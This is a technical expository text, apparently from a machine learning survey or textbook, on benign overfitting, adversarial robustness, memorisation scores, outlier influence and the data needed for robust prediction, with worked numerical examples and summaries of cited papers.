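Having many features does not by itself keep noise from raising the test error. Suppose each of the 10,000 irrelevant features had half the variance of the one before. Then rₖ would never exceed 2, and no k* would exist. Bartlett and colleagues prove that in this case the noise raises the test error by at least a fixed fraction of σ². The model would have just as many parameters, but nearly all the variation would lie in a few directions, and fitting noise there would affect ordinary predictions.

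The conditions for benign overfitting are very restrictive if the distribution stays fixed while the dataset grows. Among variances of the form 1/(k^α lnᵝ(k+1)), overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1, where the variances shrink barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. The conditions are much easier to meet if the number of features grows faster than the number of examples and every feature contains a little independent noise of equal variance. The variances before this noise is added can then fall exponentially. Independent sensor noise in each pixel would have this form, but the theorem requires a linear model and does not establish that image classifiers behave this way.

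### Why the weights become long

The conditions that keep test error low also produce large adversarial risk when the labels are noisy. Hao and Zhang, in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove this by studying the length of the learned weight vector θ̂. Like Peng and Yang, they measure adversarial risk by squared error. For perturbations of length up to ε, they show that

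$$R_{\text{std}}+\varepsilon^2\|\hat\theta\|^2\;\le\;R_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;2\big(R_{\text{std}}+\varepsilon^2\|\hat\theta\|^2\big),$$

where R_std is the test error above the unavoidable label noise, and both risks are averages over the label noise. In the worked example R_std is 0.005 for the interpolator and 0.010 for ridge with penalty 9, but their adversarial risks are about 1.15 and 0.08.

For the minimum-norm interpolator, the expected squared length of θ̂ is at least a constant times

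$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i}.$$

The numerator is the total squared label error that the model has to fit, and the denominator is the total variance of the directions it uses to fit that error. In the worked example, the ratio is 100 × 0.25 / 1 = 25. Spreading the same total variance over more features would lower test error but leave this length unchanged.

If each irrelevant feature had a tenth of its present standard deviation, the interpolator would need weights ten times as large on them to produce the same outputs on the training examples. Test error would stay at about 0.255, but an input change of length 0.02 would do roughly as much damage as one of length 0.2 does now. An interpolating model can put large weights even on features that are almost constant.

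Hao and Zhang assume that the benign conditions hold and that σ² is large compared with the total variance of the weak directions divided by n. Under these assumptions, as n grows, the interpolator's standard risk goes to zero while its adversarial risk grows without limit for any fixed ε > 0. If the worked example had 1,000 training examples and a million irrelevant features, still with a total variance of 1, R_std would fall from 0.005 to about 0.0005, while the worst output change would rise from 1.02 to about 3.2.

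Without label noise, this growth does not occur. The interpolator is then a projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs, so it can't be longer than the true weight vector.

The same paper extends the result to two-layer networks so wide that their weights hardly move during training, which makes them behave almost like linear models. But the proof requires the number of neurons to grow faster than the square of the number of input values, and that square is about 2.8 billion for a EuroSAT picture. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the mechanism than about networks of practical size.

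### Whether a ridge penalty can fix it

In the worked example it can. Ridge with a penalty of 4 has the same test error as the interpolator to three decimal places, but its worst output change is 0.28 instead of 1.02. Hao and Zhang nevertheless prove that, under additional assumptions, every choice of ridge penalty leads to

$$\frac{R_{\text{std}}(\text{ridge})}{\|\theta\|^2\,R_{\text{std}}(\text{interpolator})}+\frac{R_{\text{adv}}(\text{ridge})}{\varepsilon^2}\;\to\;\infty,$$

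where θ is the true weight vector. No single penalty can keep adversarial risk bounded and also let standard risk fall as fast as the interpolator's.

The theorem compares the standard risk with the interpolator's only as a ratio, so it does not rule out a penalty that keeps adversarial risk bounded while standard risk still goes to zero, but more slowly than the interpolator's. With a fixed dataset, a standard risk several times the interpolator's may be a minor drawback if both are tiny compared with the label noise.

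The size of the dataset does not explain why ridge does well in the example. With 1,000 examples and a million irrelevant features, ridge with a penalty of 15 matches the interpolator's test error, and its worst output change is 0.28, compared with 3.2 for the interpolator. The pattern continues as the number of examples, n, grows, if the penalty grows like √n and the number of irrelevant features like n².

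Ridge does well because the true rule uses only one feature, which has far more variance than the others. The proof assumes that both the variances and the true weights fade slowly from one direction to the next. The main requirement concerns

$$s_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\theta_i^2\big)\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)}{\|\theta\|^2\,\lambda_{k+1}^2},$$

where θᵢ is the true weight in direction i. For some k below k*, this quantity has to reach n times the square root of k*/n or n/R at k*, whichever is larger. In the worked example k* is 1, so only k = 0 counts. There s₀ is 2 and the threshold is 10. As the example grows, s₀ stays at 2 while the threshold rises like √n, so the assumption never holds.

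The assumption matters because, when useful information extends over many features of decreasing variance, a penalty strong enough to suppress the noise also suppresses some of that information. Suppose the example has a second useful feature, with variance 0.05 and a true weight of 1. The interpolator learns a weight of about 0.83 for it, while ridge with penalty 9 learns only 0.33. Test error is about 0.258 for the interpolator, 0.268 for ridge with penalty 4 and 0.283 for ridge with penalty 9.

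Hao and Zhang note that keeping only the most important directions can avoid the trade-off if either the variances or the true weights fall off quickly. In the original example, a model fitted to the useful feature alone would have a test error of about 0.253 and a worst output change of 0.20. In practice, it is hard to know how many directions to keep. The trade-off also disappears when the true signal is weak, because shrinking small weights reduces accuracy only slightly.

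### Interpolation without label noise

Avoiding an exact fit can improve robustness even when every training label is correct. Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, study linear regression with d features of equal variance and n examples. They restrict the adversary to changes perpendicular to the true weights, so the correct answer never changes. When both d and n are large and the true weight vector has length 1, the adversarial risk approaches

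$$R+\varepsilon^2P+\sqrt{\frac{8\varepsilon^2PR}{\pi}},$$

where R is the standard risk and P is the squared length of the part of the learned weight vector perpendicular to the true one.

With twice as many features as examples and no label noise, the interpolator recovers half of the true weight vector and adds a perpendicular part of length 0.5, so R = 0.5 and P = 0.25. For ε = 0.4, the formula gives an adversarial risk of 0.766. The best ridge penalty raises R to 0.517 but lowers P to 0.188, so adversarial risk falls to 0.746. A model that always predicts zero would have a risk of 1.

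The gain here is modest, but noise can't be the cause. The interpolator lacks information about half of the input directions, and it learns some sensitivity to features that don't matter. This is compatible with the result that a noise-free interpolator's weight vector is no longer than the true one, because that result limits the interpolator's sensitivity but doesn't make it the lowest possible.

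Donhauser and colleagues find a larger effect in simulated classification with 1,000 examples and 8,000 features. They trained linear classifiers adversarially, against perturbations that could change every feature by up to 0.1. Lowering the ridge penalty well past the point where the classifier fitted all the perturbed training examples increased both its standard and adversarial risk. Training for too long without a penalty did the same. The harm persisted when they restricted training to perturbations that left the correct label unchanged, so perturbations that act like label noise can't be the whole explanation.

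They conjecture that the harm comes from spreading weight over many features. In these simulations the true class depends on a single feature, but an unpenalised classifier is fitted to keep even the hardest training example far from the decision boundary, which requires putting weight on many features. An adversary who can change every feature by ε can move the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1, that sum is 1 if all the weight is on one feature and about 89 if it is spread evenly over 8,000. In the simulations, the sum of absolute weights rose and fell with adversarial risk, which supports the conjecture.

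Flipping some of the training labels lowered the adversarial risk of the unpenalised classifier, apparently because the classifier could no longer fit every perturbed example. A classifier with a well-chosen ridge penalty always did better, so this result is not a reason to add wrong labels.

The group also trained neural networks with one hidden layer of up to 10,000 units to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart, using a version of MNIST from which they had removed most label noise. Networks stopped early were more accurate under attack than those trained to convergence, by at most about five percentage points. The benefit of early stopping is therefore not limited to linear models, though its cause may be different here. A few ambiguous digits may also have remained after the cleaning.

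### Adversarial training that fits every label

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that a robust model can interpolate noisy labels for some data. They analyse a linear classifier adversarially trained to fit every label, including the wrong ones. Its standard and adversarial risk can still both come close to the share of wrong labels, η, which is roughly the lowest error any classifier can achieve when test labels are wrong as often as training labels.

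In their model, inputs from two classes form clouds centred on μ and −μ in d dimensions, with independent random variation in each coordinate. For perturbations of ordinary length up to ε, the adversarial risk after long training is at most

$$\eta+\exp\left[-C_1\left(\frac{\|\mu\|^2-4\varepsilon\|\mu\|}{(C_2+\varepsilon)\sqrt d}-\varepsilon\right)^2\right],$$

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The exponential term disappears when ‖μ‖² grows faster than √d. The theorem requires several further assumptions:

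- The share of wrong labels is below a small constant.
- The number of dimensions d is at least of order n² log n and of order n‖μ‖².
- The perturbation limit ε stays below a constant, and is small enough for a linear classifier to fit all the training examples even after the worst perturbation.

Together with the growth of ‖μ‖² this means that the class centres move apart like dʳ, with r above 1/4 and at most 1/2.

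A simplified calculation with 50 examples, five of them mislabelled, shows how the classifier can fit wrong labels and stay robust. The inputs have a million dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each coordinate, and ‖μ‖ = d^0.3 ≈ 63. Starting from zero, the first step of training gives weights proportional to the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. Each example's random part has a squared length of about a million, so its own term in the sum pushes the output for that example towards its recorded label by about a million. For a mislabelled example, the shared class signal pushes the other way by only about 160,000, so the classifier fits all 50 labels.

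The class centres are about 21 units from the decision boundary, while the cloud's standard deviation in any direction is 1. A perturbation of length 0.1 hardly matters at that distance. If ‖μ‖ were d^0.2, the centres would be only about 1.4 units away, and the distance would shrink further as d increased.

Robustness in this setting thus comes from a class signal that is large compared with the perturbation. The worked regression example differs because its useful feature keeps a variance of 1, while fitting the noise makes the weight vector longer. Classification also tolerates perturbations better than regression, since an adversary has to push an input across the decision boundary to cause an error, whereas in regression any change in the prediction counts.

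Chen and colleagues tested the theory on 50 simulated training examples with 10% label noise, averaging ten runs. They used perturbations of length 0.1, or of 0.01 per coordinate. The classifiers fitted all the training labels in every setting. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, both risks fell steadily towards 10% as d increased. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.2, they fell at first and then rose. These results confirm the predicted dependence on the class signal but don't show how often real datasets have a signal that strong.

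*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each. The theorem assumes that one patch contains the class signal and the others contain random noise perpendicular to it. The training labels are all correct, so overfitting here means learning the noise patches of the training images. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a transformer can safely memorise wrong labels.

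Their main conditions concern the number of training images N and the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise patch. N times the square of this ratio has to exceed a constant, so four times as many images allow a signal half as strong. The outcome also depends on the size of the perturbation:

| Perturbation of each patch | Result of adversarial training |
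|---|---|
| Well below the signal's length | The network learns to attend to the signal, and both kinds of test error are low |
| Up to a fraction of the signal's length | Attention stays almost uniform and the network behaves like a linear model; errors can still be low, but this takes a stronger signal or more images, and longer training |
| At least the signal's length | Every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 25% |

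The last row holds because the adversary can erase the informative patch, which leaves no information for distinguishing the classes. The proof for the first two rows also requires the number of dimensions per patch to be much larger than N².

In simulations with 2 to 22 training images of 16 patches each and perturbations of 5% of the signal's length, accuracy under attack changed from low to high roughly where the theory predicts. The group reports the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet after adding random noise to control the signal-to-noise ratio. When that ratio was low, the networks kept fitting the training set more closely but didn't become more robust. On small datasets with a weak signal, adversarial training can even reduce robustness.

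## How outliers and rare examples change a trained model

An outlier can change the model that training produces. The influence of a training example is the change in the model's predictions after removing or altering that example and retraining. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) distinguishes an example's self-influence, its effect on the prediction for that same example, from its cross-influence, its effect on the predictions for other examples. In an interpolating model, a changed label has the largest possible self-influence, but its cross-influence may still be small.

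### One wrong label in the two-model example

The minimum-norm interpolator and the ridge model with penalty 9 from the previous section are each trained on 100 examples with one useful feature and 10,000 irrelevant ones. Suppose a typing error raises the label of one example, whose useful feature has the value 1, by 10, which is 20 times the standard deviation of the label noise.

The error moves the useful weight by 10/101 ≈ 0.099 in the interpolator and by 10/110 ≈ 0.091 in ridge. The interpolator fits the rest of the error with its irrelevant weights, and the change in those weights has a squared length of about 99. Each irrelevant feature has a variance of 0.0001, so the root mean square change in predictions on new inputs is

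$$\sqrt{0.099^2+99\times 0.0001}\approx 0.14.$$

Ridge's irrelevant weights change only a tenth as much, which gives √(0.091² + 0.0001) ≈ 0.09. The interpolator is about 1.5 times as sensitive to the outlier as ridge, but about five times as sensitive to the worst input change. The ratio is smaller for the outlier because much of its effect is on the useful weight, which both models learn in nearly the same way, whereas the worst input change acts mainly through the interpolator's irrelevant weights.

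The table includes some additional variants. The last column shows how much an input change of length 0.2 affects a model trained without the typing error.

| Model | Prediction change on new inputs | Prediction change on the altered example | Output change, worst input change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.14 | 10 | 1.02 |
| Ridge, penalty 9 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 0.21 |
| Interpolator, irrelevant features a tenth as large | 0.14 | 10 | 10 |
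| Least squares on the useful feature, 100 examples | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Least squares on the useful feature, 10 examples | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

A model's sensitivity to its inputs and its sensitivity to an outlier can each change without the other. Shrinking the irrelevant features makes the interpolator ten times as sensitive to its inputs but doesn't change its sensitivity to the outlier. Cutting the training set from 100 examples to 10 makes the one-feature model ten times as sensitive to the outlier, while its sensitivity to inputs stays the same.

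Accuracy and robustness can still get worse together. The typing error lengthens the interpolator's weight vector, which raises its worst output change from 1.02 to about 2.2, while its test error rises only from 0.255 to about 0.27.

### What a limit on influence guarantees

Low influence limits the generalization gap, as Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) proved in *Stability and Generalization*. A learning method has uniform stability β if, for every training set S, every example i in it and every possible case z,

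$$|\ell(h_S,z)-\ell(h_{S\setminus i},z)|\le\beta.$$

Here h_S is the model trained on S, h_{S∖i} is the model trained without example i, and ℓ is the loss on z. The condition means that removing one example never changes the loss on any z by more than β.

Swapping one training example for a fresh one turns a test on a seen example into a test on an unseen one. A swap is a removal followed by an addition, so it changes the loss by at most 2β, and the expected gap is at most 2β too. The gap on a particular dataset stays near its expected value because no single example can move it far. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − p,

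$$R\le R_{\text{train}}+2\beta+(4n\beta+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{2n}},$$

where R is the standard risk, R_train the average training loss and n the number of examples.

Support vector machines are classifiers that minimise the average training loss plus λ times the squared length of the weights. If no input is longer than 1, their β is at most 1/(2λn). With λ = 0.5, the theorem limits the gap at 95% confidence to about 28 percentage points for 500 examples and about 3 points for 50,000. With λ = 0.01 and 500 examples, the limit exceeds 100%, so it is useless. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves that the gap can be of order β + 1/√n, and the best later bounds match this up to logarithmic factors.

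Uniform stability compares two models on the same input, so it doesn't limit how much one model's loss can change when the test input is perturbed, which is the concern of adversarial robustness. A method that ignores its training data and always returns the same jagged function has β = 0, however much that function's output changes under small input changes. If ℓ is replaced with the worst loss within a perturbation limit, the theorem bounds only the difference between adversarial error on the training set and on new data, and both errors could still be high.

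Feldman (2019) notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that interpolating methods have no useful uniform stability. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that a stable method has to accept a significant number of training errors.

A model can reproduce every training label even if each example has little influence on average. One-nearest-neighbour reproduces every label, but removing one of 500 examples can change its answer only for the inputs closest to that example, which are on average 1 in 500. The training error of such a method is a poor guide to its standard risk. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) explains that a better guide is the leave-one-out error, which is measured by testing on each example a model trained without it.

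### The memorisation score

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured self-influence in neural networks. Their memorisation score for example i is

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[h_S(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr[h_{S\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the probabilities are over the random choices made in training. The score is the chance of predicting the example's label when the example is in the training set, minus the chance when it isn't.

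Suppose the office trains 20 classifiers with its only picture of a salt lake and 20 without it. All of the first 20 label the picture "lake", but only 3 of the others do, so its score is 1.00 − 0.15 = 0.85. For an ordinary picture of a forest, 20 of the classifiers trained with it and 19 of those trained without it might answer "forest", which gives a score of 0.05. For a forest picture wrongly labeled "river", the counts answering "river" might be 20 and 0, which gives a score of 1.00. A high score can therefore indicate either a valuable picture or a labeling mistake.

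The average score over the training set equals, in expectation, the generalization gap. If the office's classifier fits all 500 pictures and gets 90% of new ones right, the average score is about 0.10, the same as if the classifier had memorised 50 pictures completely and the rest not at all.

Measuring every picture this way would take the office more than 10,000 training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead train each model on a random 70% of the examples, so each run counts as a "with" run for the examples it includes and a "without" run for the rest. By their error formula, 400 runs would estimate all 500 scores with a standard error of at most about 0.11. The shortcut inflates some scores. If the office had two pictures of salt lakes and either was enough to learn the type, removing one would change nothing. But about 30% of the subsets that lack one also lack the other, so each picture would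 get a score of roughly 0.25.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered held-out accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of randomly chosen photographs. The memorised photographs therefore contributed more to accuracy than a random set of the same size, even though some were mislabelled.

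Feldman and Zhang also found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which a memorised training photograph raised the chance of classifying a particular test photograph correctly by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test photographs, and 774 of those 888 depended on a single training photograph. Removing the training photographs in the pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

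Some of the benefit comes from flaws in the dataset, since the pairs with influences above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs mostly showed similar-looking things from different series.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the score measures generalization. In an interpolating network the first probability is always 1, so the score depends only on whether the other examples predict the label. The paper proposes measuring how well a network can predict random labels instead, since generalization can't help with those. The score is still useful for deciding whether to keep an example, though, because it indicates whether the others could replace it.

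Measurements that take less computation are less reliable or less direct. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a CIFAR-100 network, they found 38 photographs with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses one trained network to compute a score that is high for examples the rest of the training set covers well. It reports that this score correlates negatively with the CIFAR-100 memorisation scores, as intended. Memorised examples also affect one another. Attri and Guth found that networks needed fewer passes to memorise random labels when the training set was larger. The same happened with images of random pixels, as long as the batch size and learning rate stayed fixed.

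### When one example stands for a whole type

Feldman argues that accurate prediction can require memorisation. In his model, the data consist of many types, such as salt lakes or snow-covered forests. The learning algorithm isn't given the frequency of each type, and for many types it can't predict the label well until it has been trained on an example.

One of his cases, scaled to the office's 500 pictures, has 250 types that each make up 1 in 500 pictures and 125,000 types that each make up 1 in 250,000. A training set of 500 would contain exactly one picture from each of about 92 of the more common types and about 250 of the very rare ones. Memorising the 92 pictures is useful because their types make up 18% of future pictures, but memorising the 250 has almost no benefit because their types together make up 0.1%. Nothing in the data separates the two groups, so a learner has to memorise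 all 342 to get the benefit of the 92.

In general, each once-seen example that the learner fails to fit adds

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

to its expected error, compared with the best possible learner. Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen type, and τ₁ is the average frequency of a type that appears exactly once among n examples. In the office's case it is about 0.05%.

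Small datasets contain a larger share of examples that are the only one of their type. A type that makes up 1 in 500 pictures appears about 100 times in a set of 50,000 but only about once in a set of 500. Feldman also considers a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common type has frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type, and failing to fit them lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points in a ten-class problem.

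With 500 examples, the same formulas give a share of 57% and a drop in accuracy of about 8 points. The total drop is similar, but it comes from about 280 pictures instead of 8,500, so ignoring one picture lowers accuracy about 30 times as much. These figures are too pessimistic for the office, because under the same distribution 57% of new pictures would belong to types missing from the training set, and 90% accuracy would be impossible.

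Whether memorising a picture helps depends on how likely its label is to be right and how accurate the model would be without it. Suppose that memorising the picture makes the model give its label to every new picture of the same type. Expected accuracy on that type is then p, the probability that the label is right. Without the picture, accuracy would be a, so memorising helps if p is greater than a. For the only salt lake in the training set, a might be 15%, so the model should memorise a label with an 80% chance of being right. For one forest among 50, a might be 99%, so the model should ignore an equally uncertain label. Feldman proves a related result in which the added error from not fitting a single case shrinks as its label becomes less certain.

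The argument has two main requirements. First, types with a frequency near 1/n must make up a noticeable share of the data, because otherwise failing to fit rare examples adds almost no error. Second, fitting an example must change predictions for others of its type. A model that changes its prediction only at the exact training input memorises the label but learns nothing about the type.

The CIFAR-100 pairs suggest that photographs can meet both requirements. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) still considers it unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets, and warns that memorisation may lower performance when many labels are wrong. Another survey, *SoK* (2023), points out that not every memorised example significantly affects a test case. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025),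 however, argues that memorised examples may also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

### Outlier-resistant losses and trimming

With squared error, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to its error, so a large outlier has a large effect. Losses with bounded influence limit this effect. A standard choice is the Huber loss, which behaves like squared error up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. With a threshold of 1, an error of 10 affects the weights no more than an error of 1.

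Using this loss in the ridge model with penalty 9 reduces the typing error's effect on new predictions from 0.09 to about 0.01. A typing error of 1,000 would have the same effect. The model's sensitivity to the worst input change stays at about 0.21.

Replacing squared error with the Huber loss does not make the interpolator more robust to the outlier. An exact fit has no training errors, so it minimises both losses, and gradient descent from zero ends at the same minimum-norm interpolator with either. The typing error therefore still changes new predictions by 0.14. However, the Huber loss caps the gradient from large errors, so reducing the outlier's error from 10 to 1 takes about four times as long. This leaves more time to stop training before the model fits the outlier.

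Trimming means removing the examples with the largest errors and training again. It fails when the model fits the training data exactly, because all the errors are zero. Errors from early in training can still be informative, as can an example's error under models trained without it.

Outliers in the inputs can defeat both the Huber loss and trimming, even without interpolation. In a linear model, an example's pull on the weights is its error multiplied by its input values, so an extreme input can give an example a large pull even when its error is capped. Suppose one of 100 examples has a useful feature of 50 and a label of 0. Least squares on the useful feature then learns a weight of about 0.04 instead of 1, and the Huber loss gives about 0.36. After the least-squares fit, the outlier's error is only 1.9, and about eight sound examples have larger errors. Trimming the 5% of examples with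 the largest errors would therefore remove five sound examples and keep the outlier.

A model that resists outliers is less accurate when the unusual label is correct. Suppose the label that is 10 too high is the correct value for a rare type, rather than a typing error, and that members of this type share the example's irrelevant values. The interpolator would predict the next member's label to within the label noise. Ridge would be about 8.9 too low, and ridge with the Huber loss about 9.9 too low.

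Removing the hardest training images can improve average accuracy. In *Anatomy of a failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to detect tumours in prostate tissue and removed the hardest 5% of the training images. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable for stained-tissue images and rose by 2.36 percentage points for infrared images. The gain is uncertain because infrared accuracy before trimming was 76.4%, with a confidence interval of ±5 points. Minority-group membership counted towards an image's difficulty, so accuracy for those groups could have fallen even if the average rose. The networks also had not fitted their training sets exactly.

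Early stopping can protect against wrong labels only where there are enough correct ones nearby. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) study a network with one hidden layer and data that form clusters of roughly equal size. They prove that if only a small share of the labels in each cluster is wrong, a network stopped in time predicts the true label of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. With ten evenly spaced class values, that share can be at most about 2.8%, so a cluster needs at least 36 examples for the theorem to cover one wrong label. The theorem therefore never covers a wrong label on the only example of its type.

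In such cases the missing information has to come from outside the data. Getting it is practical when the dataset is small. The office could inspect the 25 pictures with the highest memorisation scores, correct any wrong labels, and collect more pictures of the types that turn out to be real.

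## How much data and how many parameters robust prediction needs

More training images can also lower a classifier's adversarial risk. Robust prediction sometimes requires many more examples than accurate prediction, even with correct labels and the best possible learning method.

### When one example is enough for accuracy

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for data in which two classes form round clouds. An example with label y (+1 or −1, equally likely) has the input

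$$x=y\theta+\sigma z,$$

where θ is the centre of the positive class, z is a vector of d independent standard normal values, and σ determines how far the clouds spread. The length of θ is √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The adversary can change each input value by up to ε.

The learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results and uses the average, w, as the weights of a linear classifier. Its accuracy under attack is

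$$\Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ‖w‖ is the length of w and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values.

With d = 3,072 (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 photograph), σ = 5 and every entry of θ equal to +1 or −1, about 42% of the weights have the wrong sign after training on a single example. The classifier still gets about 98.5% of new inputs right, because the small majority of correct signs adds up over 3,072 values while the noise mostly cancels. But an adversary can use every weight, whether its sign is right or wrong. The weights have an average absolute size of about 4.1, but their useful part is only 1, so changing every input value by 0.25 is enough to cancel the class signal.

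The table gives the error for a typical training set, calculated from the formula.

| Training examples | Unaltered inputs | Each value changed by up to 0.25 | Each value changed by up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 52% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 21% | 92% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 1% | 46% |
| 15 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 1% |

A classifier that knew θ would make almost no errors in any of the columns, so the difficulty comes from a lack of data rather than an adversary who makes the task impossible.

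Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is enough to keep error without an attack to at most 1% if σ is below a constant times d^(1/4). To keep error under attack equally low, the averaging method needs on the order of ε²√d examples, for ε up to 1/4. Every other method needs at least on the order of ε²√d / log d. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed grows roughly like √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 231 for a EuroSAT image.

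These numbers describe a rate of growth, not counts of examples. At ε = 0.25, the factor ε² alone reduces 55 to about 3.5, and the table shows that five examples are enough. If ε is below about 0.03, a single example gives robust predictions too.

The lower bound depends on how well the learner can estimate θ from n examples. When n is small compared with σ², every entry of its best estimate is close to zero. If no entry exceeds ε, the adversary can subtract the whole estimate from inputs of the positive class and add it to inputs of the negative class. The two classes then look identical given what the learner knows, so it can do no better than chance. The adversary needs only one fixed change per class, and the same changes work against every classifier trained on those examples.

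The bound is loose at realistic sizes. With 3,072 input values, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, it doesn't rule out robust learning from a single example.

### Data for which the gap shrinks

How much extra data robust prediction needs depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also analyse inputs whose values are all +1 or −1, like the pixels of a black-and-white drawing. Each class has a pattern, and each pixel matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not.

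Suppose the match rate is 60% and there are 3,072 pixels. A linear classifier trained on one example then gets almost 99% of new inputs right, but changing every pixel by 0.04 reduces it to guessing. Rounding each pixel to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes every change smaller than 1, so the same single example gives almost 99% accuracy even under attack. Linear classifiers can't round, and the number of examples they need for robustness still grows with the number of pixels.

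Thresholding works on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, which greatly reduced the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy under attack. At ε = 0.1, even an ordinarily trained network with this layer was almost as robust as the best published networks of the time. The original network could have learned such a layer, so fixing it in place reduced the network's capacity and built in information that would otherwise have had to come from data. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

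### The same gap in photographs

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. For each subset size and attack strength, they kept the best result from several training settings. On all three datasets, networks needed significantly more training examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than on unaltered images. On SVHN, the only dataset large enough to show where accuracy stops improving, accuracy on unaltered images reached its maximum with far fewer examples than accuracy under attack.

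These curves measure what adversarial training needed with the networks tested. They don't prove that every method would need as much, because the lower bound applies to the artificial clouds and not to photographs.

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified almost all 50,000 training photographs correctly even under attack. On new photographs, it classified about 87% correctly without an attack and 47% with one. The network was robust near its training photographs, so most of its failure under attack came from not generalizing that robustness to new ones. A dataset can therefore be large enough for accurate prediction but too small for robust prediction.

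### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training overfits a dataset of 50,000 photographs, as expected if that is too few for robustness. Rice and Wong (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on perturbed training examples but raises it on perturbed test examples. They call this robust overfitting. Ordinary training on standard image datasets shows comparatively little overfitting of this kind.

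On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of length up to about 0.5, stopping training early reduced the error under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. Early stopping let the original method of adversarial training match the best later methods, so part of the apparent progress of those later methods could have come from comparison with a baseline that had trained for too long. The timing of the overfitting appeared to depend closely on how the learning rate changed during training.

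Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, since Donhauser and colleagues found that adversarially trained linear classifiers overfit noiseless data as well.

### When adversarial training lowers robustness

Adversarial training usually makes a model more robust to the perturbations it trains on but less accurate on unperturbed inputs. In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found that with few examples, it can reduce both robustness and accuracy when the perturbations are what they call directed attacks. These attacks use their whole perturbation budget to hide the information that identifies the class, but leave the true class recognizable. Examples are motion blur on a flying bird or a mask over part of an object.

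Their theory concerns a linear classifier with d input values. One value is informative and equals +s or −s, depending on the class. The others are pure noise with variance 1. The adversary can change only the informative value, by less than s, so the correct answer never changes. If the number of examples n is well below d, the formula that Clarysse and colleagues derive for the error under attack is approximately

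$$\Phi\left(-(s-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(s-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}\right),$$

where ε_train is the perturbation limit in training and ε_test the limit in the attack. A larger ε_train always raises this error, whatever the value of ε_test.

The formula follows from how the classifier divides its weight between the informative value and noise. Training maximizes the distance between the decision boundary and the closest training example. The informative value separates the classes by a distance s on each side. With few examples in many dimensions, the examples are so far apart that their random noise also separates the classes, at a distance of about √(d/n). The classifier weights the two in proportion to these distances. Adversarial training moves every training example towards the boundary along the informative direction, which shrinks s to s − ε_train and leaves the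 noise unchanged. The classifier then relies more on noise, which does not help it classify new inputs.

The table applies the formula to d = 10,000 and s = 6. The attack has a limit of 4.5, and adversarial training uses the same limit.

| Training examples | Error under attack, standard training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 46% |
| 200 | 10% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 24% |

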